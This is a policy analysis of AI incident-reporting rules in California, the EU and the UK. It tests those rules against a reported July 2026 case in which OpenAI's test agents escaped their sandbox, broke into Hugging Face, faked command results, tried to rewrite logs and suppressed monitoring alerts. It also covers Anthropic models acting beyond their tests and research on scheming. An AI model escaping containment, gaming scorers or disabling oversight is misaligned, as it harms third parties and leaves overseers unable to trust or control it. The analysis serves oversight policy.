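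Cars are a similar case. The US road safety regulator investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver assistance systems between 2016 and 2021. In 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes involving these systems, and it recorded 522 between that July and May 2023. The two numbers aren't quite comparable, because an investigation takes much more work than logging a report, but the regulator clearly heard about many more crashes after the order.

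There is less evidence that compulsory reports make anyone safer. New York used its data to write new rules against operating on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body. The state recorded 25 such cases in 2002 and 17 in 2003, but a drop that small could be due to chance.

### Four fields against nine parts

The gap between proposal and law is widest in California's form. On CSET's form, a report of the broken wrist in San Diego would have covered how severe the injury was, what went wrong technically, which safeguards the laboratory already had, who built and who ran the agent, and what they had done since. California's form has four fields, none of which specifically covers any of this.

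Dixon and Frase also outlined a short form for the public, covering the incident, the AI system involved and the circumstances. California's mandatory form for the most advanced AI developers is about as short, and it doesn't expressly require the model's name.

A short form lets responders hear about an incident sooner. US federal agencies that suffer a cyber attack have an hour to notify the government's cybersecurity agency, and the guidelines leave the analysis of causes until the end for that reason. The EU's Code also leaves that analysis until the end. California requires a short first report but no longer follow-up report.

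CSET proposed a long reporting form and still wanted an investigation agency to follow up on reports. California has neither a thorough form nor investigators, though either could largely make up for the lack of the other.

California's incident report has a field for a developer's internal use of a model before release, which CSET's template lacks. CSET's form records the system's purpose and the sector that used it, which suits released products such as a pharmacy chatbot or a shop camera. California's report may therefore bring in information that CSET's much longer form would not.

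### Near misses, investigators and the public

CSET's examples of near misses include a self-driving car that runs a stop sign at an empty junction. An equivalent event involving a general-purpose model does not have to be reported in the EU, and in California it would have to be reported only if it fit the narrow deception category. Earlier drafts of both laws covered more.

Neither law created an independent investigator, which may matter more than leaving out near misses. Under the EU's Code, the developer analyses the root cause itself, mostly by looking at its model. CSET wanted investigators to examine the people involved as well, including how much they trusted and relied on the system. In the invented Belgian case, the developer could find out why its model mistook a heart attack for a falling stone, but it would struggle to find out why a tired dispatcher accepted the summary without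 listening to the call again. The same dispatcher might accept the next bad summary from a different company's model.

SB 53 comes closest to CSET's proposal on who may report, because it provides for all three of the channels CSET proposed. When Dixon and Frase surveyed the world's AI rules in 2024, only China's gave the public a way to complain. The proposals in the EU, Brazil and Canada covered only reports from companies.

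The laws go further than CSET did on only one feature, protection for people who report incidents. CSET noted only that some schemes let them stay anonymous. A think tank's proposal for a hub at NIST asked for legal protection for employees, but it took the idea from a bill, SB 1047.

### Who deserves the credit

A feature that appears in both a proposal and a law may have come from somewhere else. The proposal is more likely to be the source if it came before the legal text, a document from the drafting names it, and the drafters had no more direct source.

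The EU's basic reporting duty can't have come from either think tank. The Commission proposed its incident article in April 2021, almost three years before CSET's first paper, and negotiators agreed the duty on general-purpose models in December 2023. Dixon and Frase listed the EU's proposal among existing examples, and Shaffer Shane named the EU, along with the American and Chinese governments, as already convinced of the need for incident reporting. The drafters also had a closer source in the EU's own medical device law.

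The Code of Practice could have borrowed from CSET's template, which appeared six months earlier. Several of the Code's nine items match parts of the template, such as the dates, the people harmed, the cause and the company's response. But CSET drew on reporting systems in older industries, and anyone starting from the same systems would have arrived at similar questions.

Better evidence of influence would be a comment from CSET or CLTR on a draft of the Code, followed by a matching change in the next draft. No such case is publicly known, nor is any testimony on SB 53 that was followed by a matching change to the bill.

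In California, CSET's papers did come first. But the bill's findings name the governor's working group, not CSET, and the July 2025 text, which lists four kinds of incident, came three weeks after the group's final report. The group also had its own expertise on the subject. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue for an adverse event reporting system for AI because many risks of advanced models may only become apparent after release. Three of the paper's four authors, all at Stanford, also co-wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which uses the same medical term and makes much the same argument. Whichever text came first, the working group did not need to get the idea from CSET.

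Helen Toner, however, reviewed both CSET's 2024 paper and a draft of the working group's report. She could have passed on the paper's arguments, but her reviewing both is weak evidence that the paper shaped the report.

The content of SB 53 also suggests that it did not come from CSET's proposal. In 2023 the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, whose work the California group built on, recommended reporting the most concrete and severe events, such as deaths, substantial injuries and risks to national security. CSET criticised this as too narrow because it would miss intangible harm, such as biased decisions, which CSET considered common and just as serious. SB 53 is closer to the committee's position, since a biased decision fits none of the law's four categories of incident. Two of those categories, stolen weights and loss of control, also have clear precedents in SB 1047.

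About five weeks after the governor signed SB 53, CSET renewed its call for mandatory reporting, which Mitchell covered. Its researchers evidently did not think the law was enough.

SB 53 as enacted contains the three exclusions that the trade associations opposing the bill requested in their July letter. This is the clearest evidence linking an outside submission to the law's wording. It doesn't prove the letter was decisive, but nobody has produced comparable evidence for a think tank.

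### Research or existing safety law

There is a good case that outside research influenced California's law. The governor's academic advisers argued for incident reporting, and the legislature named them in SB 53. Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, had contained a reporting duty without their help, so he might well have tried again anyway. But the governor had commissioned their advice himself, which must have made it harder for him to veto a second bill.

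The other explanation, that legislators borrowed from existing safety law, fits the EU almost perfectly. It also explains much of the research, because CSET and the California group both drew on older industries. The general idea that companies should report failures to an outside body came mostly from those industries, in both the EU and California.

Some categories of incident, such as a model deceiving its developer or copying itself to another system, came out of the debate about advanced AI and reached SB 53 through its predecessor, SB 1047. They have no equivalent in aviation rules, and they did not come from CSET's template, which was designed for hiring software as much as for frontier models.

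### Britain, where CLTR asked the government directly

According to Verdict, CLTR published its paper shortly before the July 2024 general election, hoping that the next government would monitor AI incidents more closely. The UK government had already set up a "central function", with a team to assess and monitor AI risks across sectors, and CLTR suggested that this function could also handle incidents.

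According to Whittaker, CLTR asked in September 2025 for the UK's expected AI bill to require companies to report serious incidents. A year later, Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported that the bill had still not appeared, even under a new prime minister, Andy Burnham.

Meanwhile, CLTR began counting incidents itself. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for real cases of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its users or developers did not intend. Laboratory tests can provoke such behaviour but can't show how often it happens in ordinary use, so the researchers searched conversations with AI systems that users had posted on X. A secondary account, oracore.dev's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026*, reports 698 incidents among more than 180,000 transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026,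 with a 4.9-fold rise over the six months. It also reports that the government's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, supported the work.

CLTR's Loss of Control Observatory counted more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost double the number in June, according to AInauten's *Sharp rise in incidents of AI escaping users’ control, research finds*.

These figures have the same weakness as the press databases. People post conversations because they are strange or funny, and more people were using AI agents each month, so the rise may overstate how much worse the systems became. Common Dreams noted that most of the deception was "low-stakes". The researchers want government bodies to watch for such behaviour the way they watch for disease outbreaks, and companies' own logs would be a far better source for that than X. In 2024, CLTR had asked for a government team that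 could monitor incidents. Two years later, a think tank was doing a good part of the monitoring, with help from a government institute but no power to see company logs.

Ministers then moved quickly to address AI incidents through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates cybersecurity rules for companies that provide essential services and digital infrastructure. In early September 2026, the government widened the test for when those companies must report a cyber incident, according to Howse's *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (2026). On 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised amendments on AI, including "identifying and reporting on serious incidents and near misses", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. In its more cautious official press release, the government said it would "explore"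 changes to the bill and look at how companies could report near misses, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026).

The government tabled its amendment a week later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, and that secondary legislation and a consultation will follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

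The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill was still going through Parliament at the end of that month, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). That week Miller wrote in *Cyber security*, an opinion piece for the radio station LBC, that the AI clause would let the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. During the debate the MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of such an incident, and he said he might have to write to her.

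Miller's company, HelmGuard, monitors AI agents and so stands to gain from stricter rules, but his example is a good one. HelmGuard's defences stopped one of its agents when it tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems. He says a company would report such an event voluntarily, if at all, because no incident followed. Any duty to report the near misses that Narayan mentioned in October would then have to come from the secondary legislation or a later law.

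CLTR had been asking for two years when the clause appeared, but there was a more immediate cause. Miller writes that the Hugging Face breach in July is widely seen as the reason the Lords added AI agents to the bill. CLTR's research may have helped officials decide what to do once they wanted to act, though no public document seems to show it. The clause also covers only a small part of what CLTR described in 2024. It would not cover a companion app that encouraged a user to end his life, because that involves neither a cyber incident nor a loss of control over an agent.

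*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the absence of mandatory incident reporting among ten critical gaps in the UK's framework. The committee notes that AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents. It includes near misses in this gap, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from AISI, with powers to pause dangerous training and suspend services. Even if ministers agree, UK developers will have no general duty to report AI incidents before that session begins.

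## Testing the laws on the July 2026 Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The breach prompted British ministers to act and was the first hard test of the EU and Californian laws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called it a "warning shot" for the company and the world. But a California official said the breach fell below the state's reporting threshold, and lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covered it.

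### What happened

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking, so the results would show the models' full ability. The agents worked in "sandboxes", isolated virtual computers that were meant to have no internet access. Some of the tasks may have had no solution, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. Agents that got stuck found a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and broke in to look for them.

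METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. According to OpenAI, most agents already had the correct answer by then but wrongly believed that the scorer would reject it because they had cheated.

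An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, accounted for about 5% of the activity. OpenAI's technical report states that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently linked to cybersecurity tests.

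Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. On 16 July, before it knew who was responsible, it announced the attack and said it had told law enforcement (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). On 19 July an alert inside OpenAI led its staff to the agents. The next day the staff connected the agents to the attack and told Hugging Face. OpenAI made this public on 21 July.

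METR and Redwood had agreed to study only the agents' behaviour, not OpenAI's safeguards or response, and almost all their data came from 7 to 13 July. Most of the public evidence on what OpenAI knew, and when, therefore comes from OpenAI itself.

### SB 53's four categories

Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a legal commentary from the week after OpenAI's disclosure, found that the breach caused no physical injury and limited monetary harm, so it falls outside the categories for model weights and for harm from a catastrophic risk.

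The breach was a loss of control in any ordinary sense, because the agents escaped OpenAI's confinement and attacked a company OpenAI had not chosen. But SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone.

The only category left is deception that subverts the developer's controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The agents had certainly bypassed restrictions, but they might simply have been using every available means to solve the task.

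A month later, METR and Redwood reported findings that strengthen the case for deception. In more than 96 transcripts, over 7% of those they studied, agents had falsified the recorded results of their commands. The examples the investigators saw were tests that a reader would easily notice. Agents also tried to rewrite logs of their actions, but the transcripts did not come from those logs.

OpenAI could still argue that cheating on a test is not subverting its monitoring, since the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans" and were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer. That argument is not very strong, because OpenAI used both the scorer and the transcripts to learn what its models had done, and the category does not require the deception to succeed.

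The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest condition to satisfy. Autonomous hacking makes an AI agent more dangerous, they write, but so do most improvements in AI models. They consider this breach a long way from an event that kills dozens of people or destroys $1 billion of property.

One could reply that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The agents did both, though not at the scale the definition requires. But the deception itself has to demonstrate the risk. The most alarming part of the event was the break-in at Hugging Face, while the clearest deception was the faking of test records. A lawyer for OpenAI could therefore argue that the break-in was not deceptive and that faking the records was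 not dangerous enough.

Arnold and Llerena conclude that it is unclear whether the law covers the breach. They also point out that nobody can tell whether a model deceived its developer, or whether the risk has grown, without the detailed information that incident reports are supposed to provide.

Cal OES was less doubtful, but it stated on 10 August that the breach had not met the threshold, 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports. Cal OES may have known more than the public did, but it is unclear which condition it thought was not met. Its conclusion is reasonable, though the evidence of faked records would have justified reviewing it.

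### Does the law exclude safety tests?

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* offers a simpler explanation, that SB 53 "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running", but the law's text does not support this. Its exception for evaluations applies only in the deception category, and only to evaluations designed to elicit deception. ExploitGym, the evaluation OpenAI was running, measures hacking. Arnold and Llerena also think OpenAI's test probably falls outside the exception.

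OpenAI could try to stretch the exception by arguing that testing whether models can break through security controls also invites them to break through the controls around the test. But inviting a model to attack a practice target is different from inviting it to falsify the record of what it did.

KQED was probably right that OpenAI had no duty to report, but only because no one was injured and the deception category is narrow. If the same test had led to a patient's death, the exception would not have excused OpenAI from reporting it.

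### Earlier bills on the same facts

Judging only by its wording, the 8 July 2025 version of SB 53, which never became law, would probably have required a report. There are two main grounds for this reading, and the September amendments removed both.

One is loss of control, which the July text covered if it damaged someone's rights in money or property, with no minimum amount. The agents copied Hugging Face's private code and forced the company to investigate and repair its systems. OpenAI could have argued that the cost of a clean-up does not damage a "right", but it would have been harder to deny that copying private code does.

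The other category is deception, since the July text did not require any increase in catastrophic risk. The faked command results and the attempts to alter logs would probably have qualified, even if the agents had never touched Hugging Face. Agents also gained administrator access to a research cluster inside OpenAI on 19 July, so the category for model weights might have applied too, depending on whether they reached any weights.

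Scott Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would also have covered the breach. He has a good argument, because the bill covered autonomous action by a model and did not require injury. But lawyers could have disputed whether the breach "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm, much as they can now dispute the increase in risk that SB 53's deception category requires.

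### The EU's four harms

The duty in Article 55 already applied in July, although the Commission could not yet enforce it. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one that leads to at least one of four harms, and the breach does not clearly fit any of them.

No one died in the breach. Hugging Face is not obviously critical infrastructure, and it stopped the intrusion, so any disruption was reversible. Much depends on the qualifiers "critical" and "irreversible". *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor, labels the breach an incident because the attack compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure, which the entry's AI-written explanation treats as a disruption. The OECD's definition does not require a disruption to be irreversible.

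The copied code and compromised servers could count as serious harm to property. But the Act does not define how severe such harm must be, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of the definition's terms are undefined or vague.

The most likely fit may be the infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, because the infringement does not have to be serious. The agents used Hugging Face users' credentials. If they exposed personal data in breach of EU law, the compromise of a few accounts could count as a serious incident even if the takeover of dozens of servers did not.

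The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, fits the facts much better because it lists cyberattacks. But it is unsettled whether its five-day deadline can apply when none of the Act's four harms has occurred.

### The exemption for testing

The AI Act's gap for tests is wider than California's. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, written for the think tank cep, Küsters concludes that the breach therefore probably falls outside the reporting rules. Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI never meant to sell.

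The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026), a legal news service, reported that it was unclear how this applies to a model that escapes from a supposedly closed test. OpenAI never planned a real-world test, but from 11 July its agents were acting on another company's live systems. It would be odd if a developer needed permission to test a model on the public deliberately but fell outside the Act when it did so by accident.

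The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade association for small technology companies, gives a more direct answer. GPT-5.6 Sol had been released in Europe, and its provider had a duty to report serious incidents. The model accounted for only 5% of the activity, but OpenAI found that agents running on it had copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Since the Code's test is whether a model's involvement led directly or indirectly to the harm, that share could be enough.

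This weakens Küsters's conclusion for the July breach, but not for a similar breach in which every agent runs on an unreleased model. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) similarly conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that this breach was reportable under the Act but future ones may not be.

### What the AI Office knew

On 31 July, Commission officials said that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of their incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. That means OpenAI told the Commission by 21 July, within about a day of linking its agents to the attack.

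An early warning to officials is not necessarily a formal incident report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, states that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face hack to the AI Office. Earlier that month, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that an incident report from OpenAI had arrived but would not say when. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) linked his remarks to a different incident, in which OpenAI's agents took over a German website. But Euractiv reported that OpenAI had not filed a report on that incident, so Regnier was probably referring to the Hugging Face report.

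The German case shows what a company might leave out. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's turned DseWiki, a collaborative site for software developers, into a message board. Four security researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. Some agents also tried to exploit flaws in the site. In May, agents also targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software. Researchers said the agents had looked for a way to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. A Commission spokesman said OpenAI had sent no formal report on RubyGems either.

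Euractiv inferred that OpenAI may read "serious incident" narrowly, which seems fair. Neither event clearly caused one of the Act's four harms, so OpenAI may have acted lawfully. But the AI Office had to rely on outside researchers to learn the details.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office has since sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information, after finding the documents they had handed over voluntarily insufficient. Constantin had not independently verified the report. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, confirmed that requests had gone out about security, external evaluation and monitoring, but did not name the companies.

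### The deadlines, had a duty applied

OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July. The table counts from that date.

| Time allowed | Source of the deadline | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | A proposal from a panel advising California's governor, in November 2026 | 22 July |
| 72 hours | The New York and Illinois laws, from January 2027 | 23 July |
| 5 days | The EU's Code, for a serious cybersecurity breach | 25 July |
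| 15 days | SB 53, and the EU's Code for serious harm to property | 4 August |

Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports the 48-hour limit. OpenAI's public statement of 21 July came before all of these dates, so the state would not have learned of the breach any sooner under a shorter deadline.

The contents of a report would have mattered more. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol and described the other model only as "pre-release". A week later it said this model was an internal prototype never meant for release. It published its full account on 26 August, 37 days after it made the connection. OpenAI could have met its duty under SB 53 by filling in the law's four fields with less information than it posted on its website on the first day.

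A later starting date would give a company more time, but there is also a case for an earlier one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken over an internal system. They repaired it, and the hacking tests resumed two days later.

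None of these dates could start the reporting period for the Hugging Face breach, because the breach had not yet happened and so could not have been discovered. They could have started it for the earlier events if those had been reportable themselves. Under a 72-hour deadline, a report on the 27 June alert would have been due on 30 June, 11 days before the agents began to compromise Hugging Face's servers. Under California's 15-day deadline, it would have been due on 12 July, in the middle of the attack.

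A timely report could have stopped the attack only if somebody had acted on it. If an official had asked on 1 July why the test was still running, OpenAI's senior staff might have examined the message board, whose significance they had not grasped.

### Anthropic's breaches and the Australian websites

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. SB 53 probably did not cover these events either. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that anyone was injured, and they describe unauthorised access rather than deception of Anthropic.

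It is also less certain that the July 2025 version of the bill would have covered these breaches, because that would depend on whether Anthropic had lost control of its models. If a model attacks a real company because a badly set up test led it to mistake the company for a practice target, it is following instructions. "Loss of control" would be an odd description of that, even though the victim suffers the same harm. The breaches would fit more easily under the EU Code's heading for cyberattacks, subject to the same doubts about testing.

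The Australian case is more about privacy than sabotage. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the company's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Unless someone is injured, such access meets none of SB 53's three harm-based categories, no matter how sensitive the data is. In the EU, a leak of personal data could count as an infringement of fundamental rights obligations, but only if those obligations arise under EU law. A leak from an Australian government website that affected only Australians might therefore not qualify.

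The case also shows how late a reporting deadline can start. OpenAI was still finding new cases in late July, when it reviewed its models' activity after the Hugging Face breach. If a company finds a June intrusion in August, California's 15-day deadline starts in August. The government that owns the website has no right under SB 53 to hear about it sooner, or at all, because the law doesn't require companies to notify victims.

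### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the breach in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena in October. On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) quotes him calling the incident "entirely foreseeable".

In the suit, Bonta claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by allowing its agents to access other organisations' systems and by misleading the public about its safety. He also claims that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms a community or a considerable number of people. He wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 against each defendant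 for every violation.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 of these cases. These were not 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the figures. If they are right, incident databases could not have contained the unreported cases. Bonta's office obtained the larger number only by investigating.

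Neither claim rests on SB 53, judging by published accounts of the suit. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* lists the same two grounds as the other reports. A claim that OpenAI had failed to report the breach would have been awkward, since another state office had already told legislators that it did not have to be reported. A ban on unlawful practices could in principle cover a violation of another law, including SB 53, but no account of the complaint describes such an argument.

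The choice of law also affects the size of the penalties. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both of the named OpenAI companies, the penalties would total $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. Bonta could win much more if the court counted violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements. The order to change OpenAI's practices probably matters more to the state than either amount.

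OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

The complaint also cites a discovery that may fit SB 53 better than the Hugging Face breach. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If they did so by deceptive means during ordinary work, the exception for evaluations would not apply, and the target would have been the developer's own monitoring. The state would still have to show that this materially increased catastrophic risk. That should be easier to argue here than for the July breach, because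 an agent that can disable its monitoring can hide its later actions.

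## Whether to widen the duties

The Hugging Face breach persuaded several organisations that the reporting laws were too narrow. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 on 22 August 2026. On 18 September Governor Newsom ordered a review of the state's rules, and GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, published its own recommendations. California released the results of its review two months later, and its legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December.

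Lawmakers will have to decide whether companies must report before anyone is hurt, how to treat unreleased models, how much a report must contain, how soon it is due, and who can change the definition of an incident.

### What California's review recommends

In his order, Newsom asked state agencies how to widen the list of reportable events to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. The Government Operations Agency answered in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which it developed with four outside experts. It also consulted Cal OES, the office that had told legislators in August that the breach fell below the threshold.

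The 85-page report recommends extending the disclosure rules to loss-of-control events such as the breach (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan*, 2026). It also recommends cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and protecting contractors and former employees who report their companies (Jefferson Public Radio). A late amendment to SB 53 had removed that protection for contractors.

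These are among the milder proposals. The official announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), gives more space to independent testing, emergency shutdown orders and limits on AI that designs its own successors. The report deals only with catastrophic risk, so a biased hiring program would still not have to be reported.

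OpenAI's request only partly overlaps with the state's plan. According to a consultant's blog post, *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53* (Goryachev, 2026), the company wants monitoring of models during training and evaluation, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Neither change would lower the reporting threshold, though better monitoring would help a company notice an incident. Goryachev presents the request as a reversal by a former opponent of SB 53, but the legislature's 2025 lists of supporters and opponents do not include OpenAI.

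### Reporting before anyone is hurt

Arnold and Llerena argue that if companies had to report only massive damage or loss of life, the government would learn little it did not already know. They want companies to report model theft and loss of control even when no harm follows. SB 53's findings, which AGORA reproduces, also call for prompt warning of emerging risks, yet three of the law's four categories of reportable incident apply only after harm has occurred.

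The conditions for the remaining category, deception, are hard to judge without the details a report would contain. Arnold and Llerena would replace these conditions with a broader test of how much the information would change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. Good candidates for reporting would be unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security measures. Loss of control or deception would still trigger a report, but a report would no longer require proof of either.

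This seems to work better as a guide for people drafting a law than as a rule for companies. A company does not know what officials already understand, and almost every new frontier model does something better than its developer expected. A list of events is easier to apply, even if it misses some.

In 2025, the Chamber of Progress complained that the state might investigate companies over what a model could do. This is a fair objection to requiring a report whenever a model becomes more capable, but a much weaker objection to requiring reports of actual break-ins that injured nobody.

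The objection about noise depends on how many reports a wider rule would produce. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If five companies each had as many cases, the state would receive about 400 reports. That would be a lot for one specialist but manageable for a small team. NASA's aviation scheme, by comparison, has averaged about 46,000 reports a year.

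GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by Zaheed Kara, recommends making near misses reportable, though they could be far more numerous than incidents that cause harm. If every forbidden action that a safeguard blocks counted as a near miss, the reports would overwhelm officials. Requiring a full report only when a single remaining safeguard prevented serious harm would be more manageable.

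*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer and colleagues, says that California will need to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and that SB 53 should not be the last word. It also describes an "evidence dilemma": acting too soon can lock in bad policy, while waiting can leave people exposed to serious risks. Reporting is a comparatively light-touch way out of the dilemma because it doesn't restrict what a company does with its models.

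A workable system might sort events by urgency. Imminent danger would keep its 24-hour deadline, actual failures of control would require a brief notice and a later report, and lesser near misses would go into the quarterly summaries that large developers already send to Cal OES.

### Two candidate wordings

In October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI agents. California could adapt the guidance's definition of a "control incident". Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that one occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight, even if nobody outside the company is affected. Actions that an attacker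 directs, for example through instructions hidden in an email, do not count.

SB 53 currently covers "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". A version based on the federal definition might read:

> A frontier model takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that defeat a limit on its task or a measure that keeps it under human oversight, whether or not they cause harm.

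For deception, the change could be smaller. SB 53 requires the deception to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", a condition that the July 2025 version of the bill did not contain. Following Arnold and Llerena's reasoning, the law could remove the condition and ask about the risk in the report instead:

> A frontier model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit deception. The developer must state whether it thinks the event shows increased catastrophic risk, and why.

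The table applies both wordings to real and invented events. In one of the real events, which Anthropic disclosed in October, a model the company was testing was told to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

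| Event | SB 53 now | New loss-of-control wording | New deception wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face and fake test records | No, according to Cal OES | Yes | Probably |
| Agents inside OpenAI suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring | Unclear | Yes, unless they were told to | Yes, if they used deception |
| Anthropic's model files real visa applications | No | Probably | No |
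| An agent ignores an order to stop and destroys a bank's records | No | Yes | No |
| A model edits its logs to hide a shortcut in a spreadsheet | Probably not | Only if the edit is "significant" | Yes |
| A model told to attack a practice target attacks a real company by mistake | No | Doubtful | No |
| A criminal's email tricks an agent into leaking files | No | No | No |
| Thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt | No | No | No |
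| A pharmacy chatbot confuses weekly and daily doses | No | No | No |

The loss-of-control wording adds the most to the duties, and people would mostly argue about the word "significant". A developer could call the spreadsheet edit trivial, and an official could reply that any tampering with logs matters. Examples in the law or in guidance would help. So would a rule that counts events rather than agents, because otherwise the 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face could require 700 reports.

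"Nobody instructed it" could also be hard to apply. OpenAI had told its agents to find and exploit security flaws, and a lawyer might argue that they were following that instruction too zealously when they broke into Hugging Face. The reference to a limit on the task helps here, because the agents had to leave a closed test environment to do it. The case of mistaken identity is harder, since a model that attacks a real system it has mistaken for a practice target may have followed every instruction it had. To cover such cases, legislators could add unauthorised access to another organisation's systems as a separate category.

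Neither wording covers stolen weights. To cover them, the legislature would have to restore the July 2025 text by deleting the requirement that the theft result in death or bodily injury. This is probably the easiest change to defend, because a developer can recognise a theft without judging a model's motives, and thefts should be too rare for the reports to overwhelm anyone.

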